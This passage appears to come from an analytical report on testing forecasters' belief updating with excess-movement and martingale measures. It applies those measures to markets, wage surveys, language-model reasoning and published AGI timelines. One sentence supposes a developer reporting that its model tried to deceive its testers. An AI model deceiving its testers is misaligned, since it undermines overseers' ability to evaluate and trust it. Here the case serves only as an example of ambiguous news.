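The second collection came from FanGraphs, a baseball statistics website that recalculates each team's chance of winning after every play. Its algorithm finds similar situations in roughly the last ten years of games and calculates how often the team in that position won. In May 2008, for example, a home run by Kevin Kouzmanoff tied a game in the eighth inning and raised the San Diego Padres' chance of winning from 26.8% to 59.6%. Over 11,753 games and more than 900,000 revisions, normalised excess movement was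 0.931, which means the probabilities moved about 7% too little. Because there was so much data, this gap was more than nine standard errors from the benchmark.

Augenblick and Rabin suggest three ways a sensible algorithm could fail the test. Baseball may have changed, so that a lead that won 90% of games in the past now wins nearly all of them. The algorithm may define situations so narrowly that it finds few past games to average, which makes its output noisy. Or it may define them so broadly that it drops information it has already used. Suppose teams leading 2–0 always win and teams leading 2–1 win 75% of the time. An algorithm that looks only at the current score falls from 100% to 75% when a team trailing 2–0 scores, even though the leader is still certain to win. Only the first explanation fits the result, because the noise and the dropped information in this example would both produce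 too much movement.

The third collection came from Betfair, a large British exchange where people take opposite sides of a bet. The odds at which they trade imply a probability, which Augenblick and Rabin treated as the market's belief. They used bets on the winners of soccer, American football, baseball, basketball and hockey games, placed during the games, and kept only the first trade in each minute. Normalised excess movement was 1.046. It fell to 1.012 when they removed trades smaller than 1% of the average size, and to 1.004 when they raised that cutoff to 10%, so very small trades seem to account for most of the excess. American football stayed higher, at 1.16 with the 1% cutoff and 1.07 with the 10% cutoff.

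The table compares the three collections. The two middle columns were calculated for this report from the published totals, and for the volunteers they are averages per person per question.

| Source of the probabilities | Movement per question | Uncertainty reduction per question | Normalised excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, world events | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, baseball games | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.931 |
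| Betfair, five sports | 0.214 | 0.205 | 1.046 |

Augenblick and Rabin take the Betfair result as a hint that markets reduce the excess movement of individual traders. The comparison is loose, because the volunteers were forecasting politics over months and the bettors were watching a game. A market average can also be close to 1 because errors at different times cancel out, as a later study found.

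### Weak news, strong news and the time left

Augenblick and colleagues ran the experiment on signals of different strengths described earlier. They explain its result by proposing that people usually know which way a piece of news should move their beliefs but not how far. Someone who is unsure how strong the news is will guess a moderate strength, and so will move too far on weak news and not far enough on strong news.

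The 2023 draft of the paper by Augenblick and colleagues turns this into a formula, which they fitted to their participants' answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

If strength is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the formula implies that the average participant switches from overreaction to underreaction at the 64% signal mentioned earlier. She would treat a likelihood ratio of 1.1 as about 1.16, a ratio of 3 as 2.6, and a ratio of 20 as 7.6 (own calculations).

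By this formula, how far evidence moves people depends on how it is divided up. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and receives ten independent pieces of news, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Their combined ratio is 2.6, which should take her to 22%. If she overreacts to each piece as the formula predicts, she ends up at 33%. If she receives the same evidence as a single result with a ratio of 2.6, she reaches only 21% (own calculations). The first case looks much like repeated counting, although she has counted nothing twice. The calculation may exaggerate the effect, because people also underreact to the number of signals they receive.

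Card draws are an artificial task, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to forecast an imaginary professional game. The fans gave a team's chance of winning before and after events such as a basket that extended its lead from one point to three. The same basket is much stronger evidence in the fourth quarter than in the first. The fans partly recognised this, but compared with a statistical model of real games, they changed their forecasts too much in the first quarter and too little in the fourth, switching from overreaction to underreaction in the third.

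No such benchmark exists for real markets, so the researchers used excess movement. They returned to sports betting, with over 5 million trades on about 260,000 events, and added some twenty years of option prices on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Option prices imply a probability for each range the index might end in on a given date. Nobody can observe how strong each day's news was, so they used the time left as a stand-in, because today's news usually reveals a lot about tomorrow's share prices but little about share prices in three months.

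In both markets, movement exceeded uncertainty reduction when the outcome was far off and tended to fall below it near the end. In the options data, investors learned almost nothing per day about the final value of the index until a few weeks before the contract expired, yet the implied probabilities kept moving back and forth. Movement was equal to or below uncertainty reduction in the last two weeks, but exceeded it over the whole life of a contract.

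The 2023 draft also makes this comparison formally, by fitting a straight line through pairs of average movement and average uncertainty reduction, one pair for each amount of time remaining. Rational probabilities would give a line through zero with a slope of 1. The fitted line started above zero and had a slope below 1, so movement was too high when there was little to learn and too low when there was a lot.

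A question about AI catastrophe this century is about as far from resolution as any question people forecast, and a forecaster can learn very little about the answer from an ordinary week's news. If the pattern extends to such questions, we should expect most people who revise their numbers often to move them too much. A positive excess in an AI forecaster's record would then be fairly ordinary.

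There are good reasons not to rely on this. The market data cover hours for sports and months for options, so they don't show what happens over decades. Time remaining was also only a proxy for how weak the news was, and it may be a poor one for AI, where a single new system could be strong evidence about a question that won't resolve for thirty years. And if a forecaster publishes only twice a year, six months of weak news may add up to strong evidence between updates.

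The explanation also depends on people knowing which way the news points. Augenblick and colleagues expect people to underreact when they don't know, and they allow that some news is so weak that nobody notices it. The direction of AI news is often ambiguous. If a developer reports that its model tried to deceive its testers and that the testers caught it, one reader may become more worried and another less. It's quite possible that forecasters overreact to new benchmark scores, which point clearly in one direction, and underreact to reports like this one.

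### Wage expectations, and the wrong starting point

Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found far more excess movement than any of the studies above. They used a nationally representative survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Every four months, respondents give the best wage offer they expect in the next four months, and then the probability that the best offer will fall in each of six ranges. Brown and Chan calculated movement and uncertainty reduction for each range and summed each across the ranges. Among 2,456 people surveyed between 2015 and 2019, average movement was 0.936 and average uncertainty reduction was 0.181. The normalised value, movement divided by uncertainty reduction, was therefore 5.18.

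Some of this excess may come from the survey itself. The six ranges depend on each person's estimate of their best offer, so they change from one survey to the next. To compare two answers, Brown and Chan fitted a smooth curve to the second and calculated how much probability it placed in the first answer's ranges. Respondents received $15 per survey regardless of accuracy. Beliefs moved nearly as much among people who had received no job offers as among people who had, with normalised values of 5.14 and 5.32. This suggests that the movement was not mainly a reaction to offers, although people also learn about wages from colleagues and the news, and hearing nothing from employers is informative too.

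Brown and Chan's simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain their result. Conlon and colleagues, whom they cite, used a different method on the same survey and estimated that people raise their expected wage by $0.47 for every extra dollar in an offer they receive, when a rational person would raise it by $0.16. Both analyses found that people update too much, but 518% is probably best read as an upper estimate.

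They also point out that a group of people can fail the test even when each of them updates perfectly. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, a forecaster believes it has a 70% chance, and she then learns the answer. Half the time her belief rises by 0.3 and half the time it falls by 0.7, so her average movement, measured as the squared change, is 0.29. Her uncertainty falls by 0.21, and the excess of 0.08 comes entirely from her starting belief.

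The effect is larger at the low probabilities common in AI risk. If a forecaster starts at 5% on questions where the right starting probability is 10%, her expected movement by resolution is 0.0925 and her initial uncertainty is 0.0475. Her normalised excess movement is therefore about 1.95, even though she applies Bayes' rule perfectly (own arithmetic). If a group of forecasters all began too optimistic about AI, they would show excess movement as they updated on the evidence, and the test could not distinguish this from overreaction.

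Each person in the wage survey gave at most three answers, so Brown and Chan could test only the population as a whole. Their result is evidence that people in general change their beliefs about their own prospects too much, but it can't identify which of the 2,456 respondents did.

### Language models that reason for longer

Language models are easier to test than people because they can answer thousands of questions on demand. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's probability before reasoning predicted how that probability would change. They used forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and paper acceptance decisions at a machine learning conference. The models reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves. Because a model's own confidence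 figures are unreliable, a second model read the text and assigned a probability to each stage of the reasoning.

The Martingale Score is the slope M in a straight-line fit across many questions:

change in probability = M × starting probability + constant + error

If the model updates rationally, M should be zero apart from chance. A positive M means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. For example, if M is 0.2 and the average probability starts at 50% and doesn't change, probabilities that start at 80% rise by 6 points on average, and those that start at 20% fall by 6 (own illustration).

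This measure is closely related to excess movement, but it has the opposite sign. Averaging the one-step formula over all the questions gives

average excess movement = −2 × M × (variance of starting probabilities) − 2 × (average starting probability − ½) × (average change)

(own derivation). If there is no average drift, the last term disappears and a positive M always means too little movement. The main difference is that excess movement measures drift toward or away from 50%, while the Martingale Score measures it relative to the average starting probability.

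He and colleagues found entrenchment across the models they tested, in all three subject areas and with different instructions, including instructions to think critically. It was stronger in forecasting than in the other areas, with step-by-step reasoning, and in some models, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. Where the right answer was known, higher entrenchment scores went with less accurate forecasts. The score doesn't use the answers, so this result suggests that a test of updating alone can reveal something about accuracy.

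The measurement could be flawed if models hedge at the start of an answer and write more firmly at the end. A judge that took the early hedging literally would record probabilities too close to 50% at the start, producing a positive M even if the underlying estimate had not changed. He and colleagues obtained consistent results with several judge models, but all of the judges could misread hedging in this way.

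The Martingale Score also can't be applied to one person's record on one question. He and colleagues used a single starting and final probability for each of many questions, so a rational forecaster's expected score is zero. The expected score isn't zero when it is calculated from successive forecasts on one question. Suppose a rational forecaster starts at 50% and moves up or down ten points twice, with equal chances each time. The slope is 0 if both moves go the same way and −2 if the second reverses the first. Her average slope is therefore −1, which would make her look like a severe overreactor, even though her average excess movement over the same four paths is zero (own calculation).

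### Language models that receive data

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, applied both measures to models that receive real experimental results. Five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, searched seven data sets of existing measurements for the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions. In each round, a model proposed a batch of experiments and then received their results from the data set.

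Akke and colleagues estimated the models' beliefs in two ways. A judge model read the models' reasoning and assigned a probability that each ingredient, such as a particular chemical, belonged to the best candidate. The researchers also inferred probabilities from the experiments the models chose. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.76 over more than 670,000 beliefs, which is some reassurance that the judge was measuring something real.

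They first had to correct both measures for noise. A judge's readings contain random error, and the error in a starting probability adds 2σ² to the excess movement of each revision, as it does for careless human forecasters. It also biases the Martingale Score. If a starting probability is recorded too high by chance, the next change will tend to look like a fall, so a rational model's expected slope is not zero but

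−σ² ÷ (variance of true starting probabilities + σ²).

If the true probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 points and the errors have one of 10 points, the slope is about −0.14 (own derivation and arithmetic). Noise therefore makes a rational forecaster appear to overreact on both measures. He and colleagues reported the opposite pattern, entrenchment, so noise in their judge's readings may have hidden some of the entrenchment.

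After the correction, Akke and colleagues found that the models overreacted to the data rather than becoming entrenched. Excess movement was positive and the Martingale Score was negative in every round. The largest changes came after the first batch of results, and later revisions were closer to the rational benchmark. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the chemical names with generic labels or removed the chemical information altogether, so having more background knowledge did not make the models hold on to their initial views.

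The two studies can both be right, because they tested different situations. In the first, the models mostly elaborated on their own reasoning, and in the second, they received new measurements every round. Akke and colleagues suggest that entrenchment had previously appeared when a model knew a lot and received little data, and overreaction when it knew little and the data were weak. They cite another experiment in which language models given the card-drawing task overreacted to weak signals, as people do. In their own study, the models had rich background knowledge and received a few noisy results, and they overreacted. This explanation of the difference is still a hypothesis, because no one has yet run both designs on the same models and the biochemical study is a recent preprint.

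The noise correction matters at least as much for human forecasters, whose published numbers are often offhand. Suppose a rational forecaster's probability of catastrophe stays at 10%, but the numbers she gives interviewers are off by about 5 percentage points in either direction. Each revision then adds about 0.005 to her expected excess movement, so twenty revisions add 0.10. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% should expect only 0.09 of total movement before the question resolves (own arithmetic). Testing her record therefore requires knowing which numbers she meant as considered estimates.

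## Turning AI forecasts into a record that can be tested

People who forecast AI often publish a year instead of a probability. If a forecaster says "AGI around 2040", then "2032", then "2045", she has changed her mind a lot, but those three years alone aren't enough to tell whether she changed it too much.

### Why a list of dates is not enough

Suppose first that the years are expected dates, meaning averages of the possible years weighted by their probabilities. A rational forecaster's expected date has the martingale property, just as her probabilities do. This requirement rules out almost nothing, because Augenblick and Rabin proved that for any sequence of expected values, however volatile, some pattern of news would lead a rational forecaster to produce exactly that sequence with a probability as close to 100% as one likes.

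The argument gives the forecaster a tiny chance of extreme news at every step. Say she is at 2040 and we want her to be 99% sure of moving to 2032. Her average must stay at 2040, so the other 1% has to satisfy

0.99 × 2032 + 0.01 × x = 2040,

which gives x = 2832. She is rational if she sees a 1% chance of learning something, perhaps a proof that AGI needs an entirely new kind of physics, that would move her expected date to 2832. She almost certainly won't learn it, so she almost certainly moves to 2032. The same trick works for the next step and the one after. If the chance of extreme news is 0.1% at each of 20 steps, she completes the whole sequence 98% of the time (own arithmetic).

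An expected arrival date can't move as freely as the general proof allows, because AGI can't arrive in the past. A 99% chance that her expected date rises from 2032 to 2045 would require a 1% chance that it falls to the year 745. Measured from the start of 2026, her expected wait can't be negative, so the chance that it ever rises from 6 years to 19 is at most 6/19, or 32%. Repeated large rises in her expected date would therefore count against her (own calculation).

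But forecasters usually publish medians, and even that limit doesn't hold for medians, because they lack the martingale property. A forecaster's median is the year by which she gives AGI a 50% chance. If she thinks AGI will come in 2030 with probability 60% and in 2060 with probability 40%, her median is 2030. Once she learns the answer, her median will be 2030 or 2060, and the average of those, weighted by her probabilities, is 2042. So she rationally expects her median to rise by twelve years (own example).

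A forecaster's median can also swing by decades when her beliefs have hardly moved. Augenblick and Rabin describe two politicians who take turns to speak, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance per turn of a gaffe that loses the election. An observer's probability that the first will win alternates between 50.03% and 49.97%, and there is a more than 90% chance that this continues for a hundred turns. Suppose the forecaster believes that AGI will come in 2030 if the first politician wins and in 2060 if the second does. Over those hundred turns, her median date jumps thirty years at every turn, although she has made no mistake and the total movement in her probability is 0.000025 (own application). Conversely, if her probability of the 2030 date rises from 51% to 99%, her median doesn't change.

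### Two ways to restore the scale

The tester has to measure the size of a change against how unsure the forecaster was. One way is to use her probability for every outcome. The tester divides the possible dates into ranges, calculates movement and uncertainty reduction for each range as if it were a separate yes-or-no question, and adds up the results. Augenblick and Rabin showed that a rational forecaster's total movement equals her total uncertainty reduction on average, because the two are equal on average for each range. Brown and Chan applied this version to wage expectations.

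Here is a forecaster who gives probabilities for three ranges on three dates (own calculations).

| Range | First | Second | Third | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 30% | 40% | 25% | 0.0325 | 0.0225 | 0.010 |
| 2031 to 2040 | 40% | 35% | 40% | 0.0050 | 0 | 0.005 |
| After 2040, or never | 30% | 25% | 35% | 0.0125 | −0.0175 | 0.030 |
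| Total | | | | 0.0500 | 0.0050 | 0.045 |

The question about 2030 alone would have shown an excess of only 0.010. The extra rows are not independent evidence, because the three probabilities must add up to 100%, so a rise in one forces a fall elsewhere. With several ranges, the total excess of one step equals −2 times the sum of p × (q − p), so it is positive when probability shifts from the likelier ranges to the less likely ones (own derivation). Which ranges count as likely depends on where the tester drew the boundaries, so the tester has to choose the ranges before looking at the numbers.

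The other remedy keeps the expected date but also records the forecaster's variance, which is the average squared distance she expects between the true date and her expected date. Augenblick and Rabin proved that the expected sum of squared changes in a rational forecaster's expected value equals the expected fall in her variance. If the question resolves, her variance falls to zero, so the expected sum equals the variance she started with. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 with a standard deviation of 10 years has a variance of 100. The squares of four five-year revisions add up to 100, which is all the movement she should expect before AGI arrives (own arithmetic).

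Far-future dates make AGI timelines hard to test. A forecaster who gives some probability to AGI never arriving has no finite expected date. Even if she is certain it will arrive, unlikely late dates can dominate the variance. Suppose she puts 90% on dates around 2035, with a standard deviation of 5 years, and 10% on 2135. Her variance is 922, and 900 of it comes from the gap between the two groups (own arithmetic). She could revise the near dates wildly, and the movement would still look tiny compared with that variance.

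If a tester knows only the earliest and latest possible values, Augenblick and Rabin give a weaker limit: expected movement is at most the distance from the starting value to the earliest value multiplied by the distance from the starting value to the latest. For an expected date of 2040 and possible dates from 2026 to 2126, the limit is 14 × 86 = 1,204, about 12 times the limit of 100 for a standard deviation of 10 years (own arithmetic).

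### From published dates to one probability

The practical way to test most AI forecasters is to turn each of their statements into a probability for one event, because probabilities are already on a fixed scale. Mitchell suggested this too in a 2008 paper on the same problem in economic forecasts. The tester should work in this order.

1. Fix one event, with a deadline and a definition, such as "AGI, defined as AI that can do nearly all purely intellectual work at human cost or less, by the end of 2030".
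2. Collect every dated statement the forecaster has made about it, including the dull ones, and keep her exact words next to each number.
3. Use her own probability wherever she gave one. Where she gave dates, convert them with a stated family of distributions, a formula for a curve whose shape depends on a few numbers.
4. Repeat the conversion with other families, and run the test on each version.

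Analysts of surveys already make such conversions. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains how this works for a large survey of AI researchers conducted in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. An analyst has to fit a continuous distribution to each answer and then combine the distributions, and both steps require judgement. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Atkinson did this for a collection of published AGI forecasts, using the gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long right tail. The combined forecast gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100. This was close to the earlier combined forecast that Atkinson was updating, which had used another method.

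No distribution family is obviously right. In the online discussion *What's a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?*, one contributor with a median of about 2030 described a curve that peaks a bit earlier and then tapers off slowly, a shape that many families have.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. At the start of 2026, a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2035 and a 90% chance by the end of 2055. A year later, her dates for the same probabilities are the ends of 2031 and 2041, and a year after that they are the ends of 2037 and 2057. The event is AGI by the end of 2030. Each family below exactly matches all three pairs of dates (own calculations).

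| Family | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 21% | 40% | 8% | 0.136 | 0.092 | 0.044 |
| Log-logistic | 20% | 39% | 8% | 0.131 | 0.084 | 0.047 |
| Gamma | 27% | 42% | 16% | 0.086 | 0.062 | 0.024 |
| Weibull | 28% | 42% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.060 | 0.023 |

The excess is about twice as large with the first two families as with the other two. All four give nearly the same result in 2027, when the deadline is close to her median, and they differ most in 2028, when 2030 is far out in the early tail. A tester should therefore choose a deadline near the years she discussed. The record doesn't support a verdict if the result depends on which family is used.

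A forecast that gives only a median is harder to convert into a probability, because the tester has to assume a spread. With a log-normal curve and a median ten years away, the chance of AGI within five years is 8% if the forecaster's 90% date is 19 years away and 28% if it is 47 years away (own calculation). Using the same spread throughout keeps changes in the tester's assumption from adding movement. Mixing converted figures with probabilities she stated herself would also add movement, since a curve might give 21% where she would have said 28%.

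The conversion doesn't remove the effect of a deadline drawing nearer, which needs separate treatment.

### When the question changes

Forecasters don't always mean the same thing by AGI. Suppose someone gives 20% to a strict definition that requires the AI to also do physical work, and 40% to a loose one that doesn't. If she alternates between the two definitions, starting with the strict one, her first five forecasts are 20, 40, 20, 40 and 20%. This record has movement of 0.16 and no uncertainty reduction, although she never changed her mind. Switching back and forth always pushes the test toward too much movement, but a single permanent switch can push it either way. Going from 20% to 40% adds an excess of 0.12, and going from 60% to 80% adds −0.04 (own arithmetic).

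The solution is to end the belief stream when the definition changes and start a new one. This does little harm to the tests, since the means test averages single revisions from any number of streams and a betting test can carry its winnings from one stream to the next.

Mixing conditional and unconditional forecasts causes a similar error. A forecaster's probability of catastrophe if AGI is built by some date is always at least as high as her probability that AGI is built by then and causes a catastrophe. If the first is 40% and the second is 10%, each switch from one to the other and back adds 0.18 of spurious movement to her record.

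Even a record that contains only conditional forecasts can't be tested directly, because a rational person's conditional probability need not have the martingale property. Suppose progress in AI will turn out to be either fast or slow, with equal chances. If it's fast, AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by the deadline, and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If it's slow, both figures are 10%. A rational forecaster's probability of catastrophe given AGI is 46% today, because most of the cases in which AGI arrives are fast ones. When she learns whether progress is fast or slow, that probability will become 50% or 10%, so she expects it to fall by 16 points, to an average of 30% (own example).

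This drift can bias the test in either direction. A tester can remove this bias by multiplying each conditional forecast by the probability she gave the condition on the same date. Here that gives 23% today and either 45% or 1% afterward, which average 23%. If she never said how likely the condition was, the tester should leave the conditional forecasts out.

### Noise and rounding

Independent random errors in published numbers always bias the test toward finding too much movement, because they add twice their variance, 2σ², to the expected excess of each revision.

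To test the effect of such errors, Augenblick and Rabin added them to their simulation of a forecaster who receives 20 signals and then learns the answer. They measured the size of the errors by the width of the range that would contain 95% of her reported probabilities when her real belief was 50%.

| Width of the band | Normalised excess movement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 point | 1.001 |
| 5 points | 1.006 |
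| 10 points | 1.022 |
| 20 points | 1.084 |

A band of 20 points means that the simulated forecaster usually reports within 10 points of what she believes, which seems realistic for offhand remarks in interviews. This noise produces 8% too much movement. Her true belief changes a lot because real news keeps reaching her, so noise distorts her result less than it would for someone whose true belief hardly changes.

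They add that very large random swings might reflect real day-to-day changes in what a person believes, in which case the test should count them.

Akke and colleagues estimate the noise from the forecaster's record. An error in one forecast shifts the change before it and the change after it by equal amounts in opposite directions. In a rational forecaster's record, the product of two successive changes therefore averages −σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. Multiplying that product by −2 estimates the 2σ² to subtract from the measured excess movement. They tested this on 300 simulated runs of a perfectly rational agent with noise added to its beliefs. The excess was 0.024 per revision before the correction, close to the predicted 0.025, and −0.001 after it, indistinguishable from zero.

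For a single person's record the correction can go badly wrong, because a real overreaction followed by a retreat looks the same as noise. The earlier forecaster counted two reports separately and went from 50% to 90%, then noticed the overlap and went back to 75%. Her excess is 0.06 per revision. The product of her two changes is −0.06, so the method would put the noise at 0.12 per revision and leave her with an excess of −0.06, as if she had moved too little (own calculation).

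A safer estimate comes from two statements she made within a few days of each other, with no important news in between. The squared difference between them averages 2σ², the amount to subtract from each squared revision. If she said 10% on one podcast and 15% on another that week, the estimate is 0.0025 (own derivation). One pair gives only a rough figure, so a tester should look for several.

Rounding can bias the test in either direction. In the same simulation, rounding to the nearest 1, 2 or 5 points left normalised excess movement within 0.002 of the benchmark, while rounding to the nearest 10 raised it to 1.094. When Augenblick and Rabin varied the strength of the signals and kept the 5-point rounding, the figure ranged from about 0.99 to 1.05.

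Rounding can raise or lower a forecaster's measured movement, depending on where her beliefs lie relative to the round numbers. If her probability moves back and forth between 14% and 16% and she reports to the nearest ten, she alternates between publishing 10% and 20%, and each change counts as 0.01 of movement instead of 0.0004. If it stays between 11% and 14%, she publishes 10% every time and appears never to change her mind. Repeating the test with each number shifted a few points in either direction shows whether the result depends on rounding.

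### Updates that never reach the record

As noted earlier, the gaps left when a forecaster doesn't announce every change of mind keep the expected excess at zero, because the published numbers match those of someone who receives the same news in larger pieces. Gaps can still change the excess in a single record. Augenblick and Rabin's example stream of 40, 60, 70, 40, 20 and 30% has an excess of 0.16. An outsider who sees only every other number gets 40, 70 and 20%, with an excess of 0.26 (own arithmetic).

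The expected excess stays at zero only if the decision to publish doesn't depend on the belief. Suppose a forecaster is at 10% and will soon move to either 20% or 0%, with equal chances, but publishes the new forecast only if it is higher. Half the time, her record shows a move from 10% to 20%, with an excess of 0.08. The other half, it contains only the 10%, with an excess of zero, because she never publishes the fall to 0%, which would have had an excess of −0.08. The average excess is therefore 0.04 instead of zero (own example).

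Once a question has resolved, the tester can correct for selective reporting by adding the known outcome to the end of the record. Augenblick and Rabin note that expected belief movement then equals expected uncertainty reduction over the whole stream, even when people choose when to speak based on their beliefs. A fall in probability that the forecaster never reported appears in the last step. For an open question, the nearest substitute is a closing forecast. The tester picks a date in advance, asks the forecaster for her probability on that day, and adds it to the record whatever it is. If she won't answer, the record is biased toward whatever prompts her to speak.

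Interviewers create a similar bias when they call a forecaster only after dramatic news. Suppose a new model moves her from 20% to 35%, which she reports, and over the next quiet months she drifts down to 25% without telling anyone. Her published excess is 0.09, but it would be 0.06 if the decline were included. For a forecaster above 50%, the same habit makes her beliefs appear to move too little. If alarming news moves her from 70% to 80% and she then drifts back to 75% in private, the published excess is −0.04 and the true excess is −0.01 (own arithmetic).

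People also repeat striking numbers more often than ordinary ones, so a tester who gathers forecasts from news coverage will collect too many extreme values. This usually adds excess movement to the record.

### Group medians

A forecasting site or panel may publish the median of its members' probabilities every month. If the members change, the median can move even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 25 people answer each month, drawn afresh from a large population whose answers are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 points. The median then has a random error of about 6 points, which adds about 0.008 to the excess movement with each revision. Over twelve months that comes to 0.09, more than a third of the total movement a rational forecaster starting at 50% should expect before the question resolves (own calculation).

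Keeping the same members removes this error but leaves another that works in the opposite direction. Suppose two people start at 50% and each receives a private signal that is right three times in four. If both signals favor the event, both people move to 75%, and so does their median. When they share their signals, both move to 90%. Each has updated correctly, but the group's probability was bound to rise at that step, and the step's excess movement is −0.075 (own example). A group whose members gradually learn what the others know will therefore tend to show too little movement, so a tester who wants to judge one person's updating has to follow that person's own forecasts.

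### Testing whole distributions

Some forecasters publish a full curve of probabilities over dates each time they update. Reducing each curve to one event discards most of the curve. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) offers a test that uses all of it. The test starts from a standard check on forecasts of many different quantities. The checker finds where each outcome fell in the distribution the forecaster gave for it, as a number between 0 and 1. If she put 40% of her probability below the actual outcome, the number is 0.4. When the forecasts are well calibrated, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.

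Wilkinson and Ferro test forecasts of a single unresolved quantity by drawing a random value from the forecaster's next distribution and treating it as the outcome for her present one. For AGI, a tester would draw a year from her 2027 distribution, perhaps 2034, and record the probability that her 2026 distribution gave to AGI by 2034. The tester would repeat this for each pair of neighboring distributions. If every distribution equals the average of the distributions that might follow it (the martingale property for whole distributions), these probabilities are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The tester can check this with any standard test of uniformity, without making assumptions about the news.

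One of their examples shows what the new test adds. A forecaster predicts the sum of many independent random steps, which she sees one at a time. Each step has variance 1, but she believes it has variance 4. Her expected value is always correct, and its revisions average zero and are uncorrelated, so she passes the usual checks on revised point forecasts. But her curves are too wide, so the numbers from the new test bunch in the middle.

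The bunching is slight while many steps remain. With ten steps left after the next forecast, the normal score behind each number has a variance of 0.93 instead of 1, and reliably detecting this difference would take roughly 3,000 revisions. Augenblick and Rabin's test, which compares movement in the expected value with the fall in variance, shows the same fault far more clearly. Her expected value moves by an average of 1 per step in squared units, while her stated variance falls by 4, giving a normalised value of 0.25 (own calculations). Drawing random years also adds chance variation, so two testers with the same record can get different results.

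The test can also miss a fault if it compares only consecutive forecasts. Wilkinson and Ferro constructed three successive forecasts that pass when each is compared with the next but fail when the first is compared with the third. A tester should therefore also compare forecasts that are not consecutive. Like the movement test, this one mainly checks whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. A forecaster whose curves described some unrelated quantity would fail only at the last step, when the real outcome arrived.

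The main obstacle to testing AI forecasts is that the record is short. Six published curves for an open question yield five numbers between 0 and 1, which are too few for a test to reject anything but the most lopsided pattern.

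## The test applied to two published AGI forecast records

Few people have published their AGI forecasts as fully as Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, co-written with Lifland, in April 2025. In January 2026, after several newspapers had misreported their views, the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed the medians both men had given for AGI since 2018, with links and many of their reasons. That list and later updates provide enough dated forecasts to run the test.

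Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the dates themselves, but they did not convert them into probabilities and might reject the assumptions behind the conversion. Their records are not independent, because the two men work together, share a forecasting model and have influenced each other's dates. The group defines AGI as AI that matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work.

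### The forecasts and the reasons for them

On the forecasting site Metaculus, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance in 2018 that AI would match human intelligence by 2040. He raised this to 40% in early 2020. The AI Futures Project guesses that these figures correspond to medians of about 2070 and 2050. In November 2020 he gave about a 50% chance that a "point of no return", after which people can no longer change how things turn out, would come by 2030. By August 2021 his median for AGI itself was 2029. The project lists no reason for this large change. OpenAI's publication of GPT-3 in mid-2020 may partly explain it.

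His median dropped to 2027 in late 2022, around the time he joined OpenAI, and stayed there for two years. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028. He said his main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about how much AI would still have to learn after it mastered the benchmarks, and that the slowdown in gains from pretraining had probably also shaped his intuitions.

In August 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. That month Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought very fast progress in 2025 quite possible, but that AI had progressed somewhat faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps. By November Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", because events were running slower than the scenario, and in January 2026 his median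 was December 2030.

Lifland's median in 2021 was about 2060. He says he was discounting the views of people in AI safety because he thought they were prone to short timelines. He moved to 2050 in July 2022 because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, one on math and one on general knowledge. By January 2024 his median was 2038, probably because of GPT-4 and other fast progress, though he doesn't remember exactly why. In mid-2024 he moved to 2035, partly, he thinks, because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines.

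He moved his forecast to 2032 in December 2024 because of early results from the group's timelines model and higher scores than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skill. The following April he moved it to 2031 because of two versions of the same model. In July 2025 he went back to 2033 after the group corrected the model, and also because of what he calls "downlift", apparently evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved to 2035 in November because of early results from a new model, and his forecast was still 2035 in January 2026.

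Both men then reversed direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, reports that their AGI medians moved about a year and a half earlier. The group's reasons included the impressiveness of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the rapid spread of coding agents, and faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research nonprofit METR.

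### Converting the medians

The event for the test is AGI by the end of 2030. The conversion assumes that the time remaining until AGI follows a log-normal curve with a log standard deviation of 0.8, called the spread from here on. The probability is then the share of the normal, bell-shaped curve that lies below

ln(years to the deadline ÷ years to the median) ÷ 0.8.

For Kokotajlo in mid-2018, the deadline was 12.5 years away and the median 52 years away. The formula gives −1.78, and 3.7% of the area under the normal curve lies below that. The calculation treats a median of "2030" as mid-2030, as the AI Futures Project does in its graph, and dates each forecast to near the middle of its month.

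Both men also stated some probabilities directly, so the assumed spread can be checked against them (own calculations).

| Forecast | Stated | Converted with a spread of 0.8 | Spread that would match |
|---|---|---|---|
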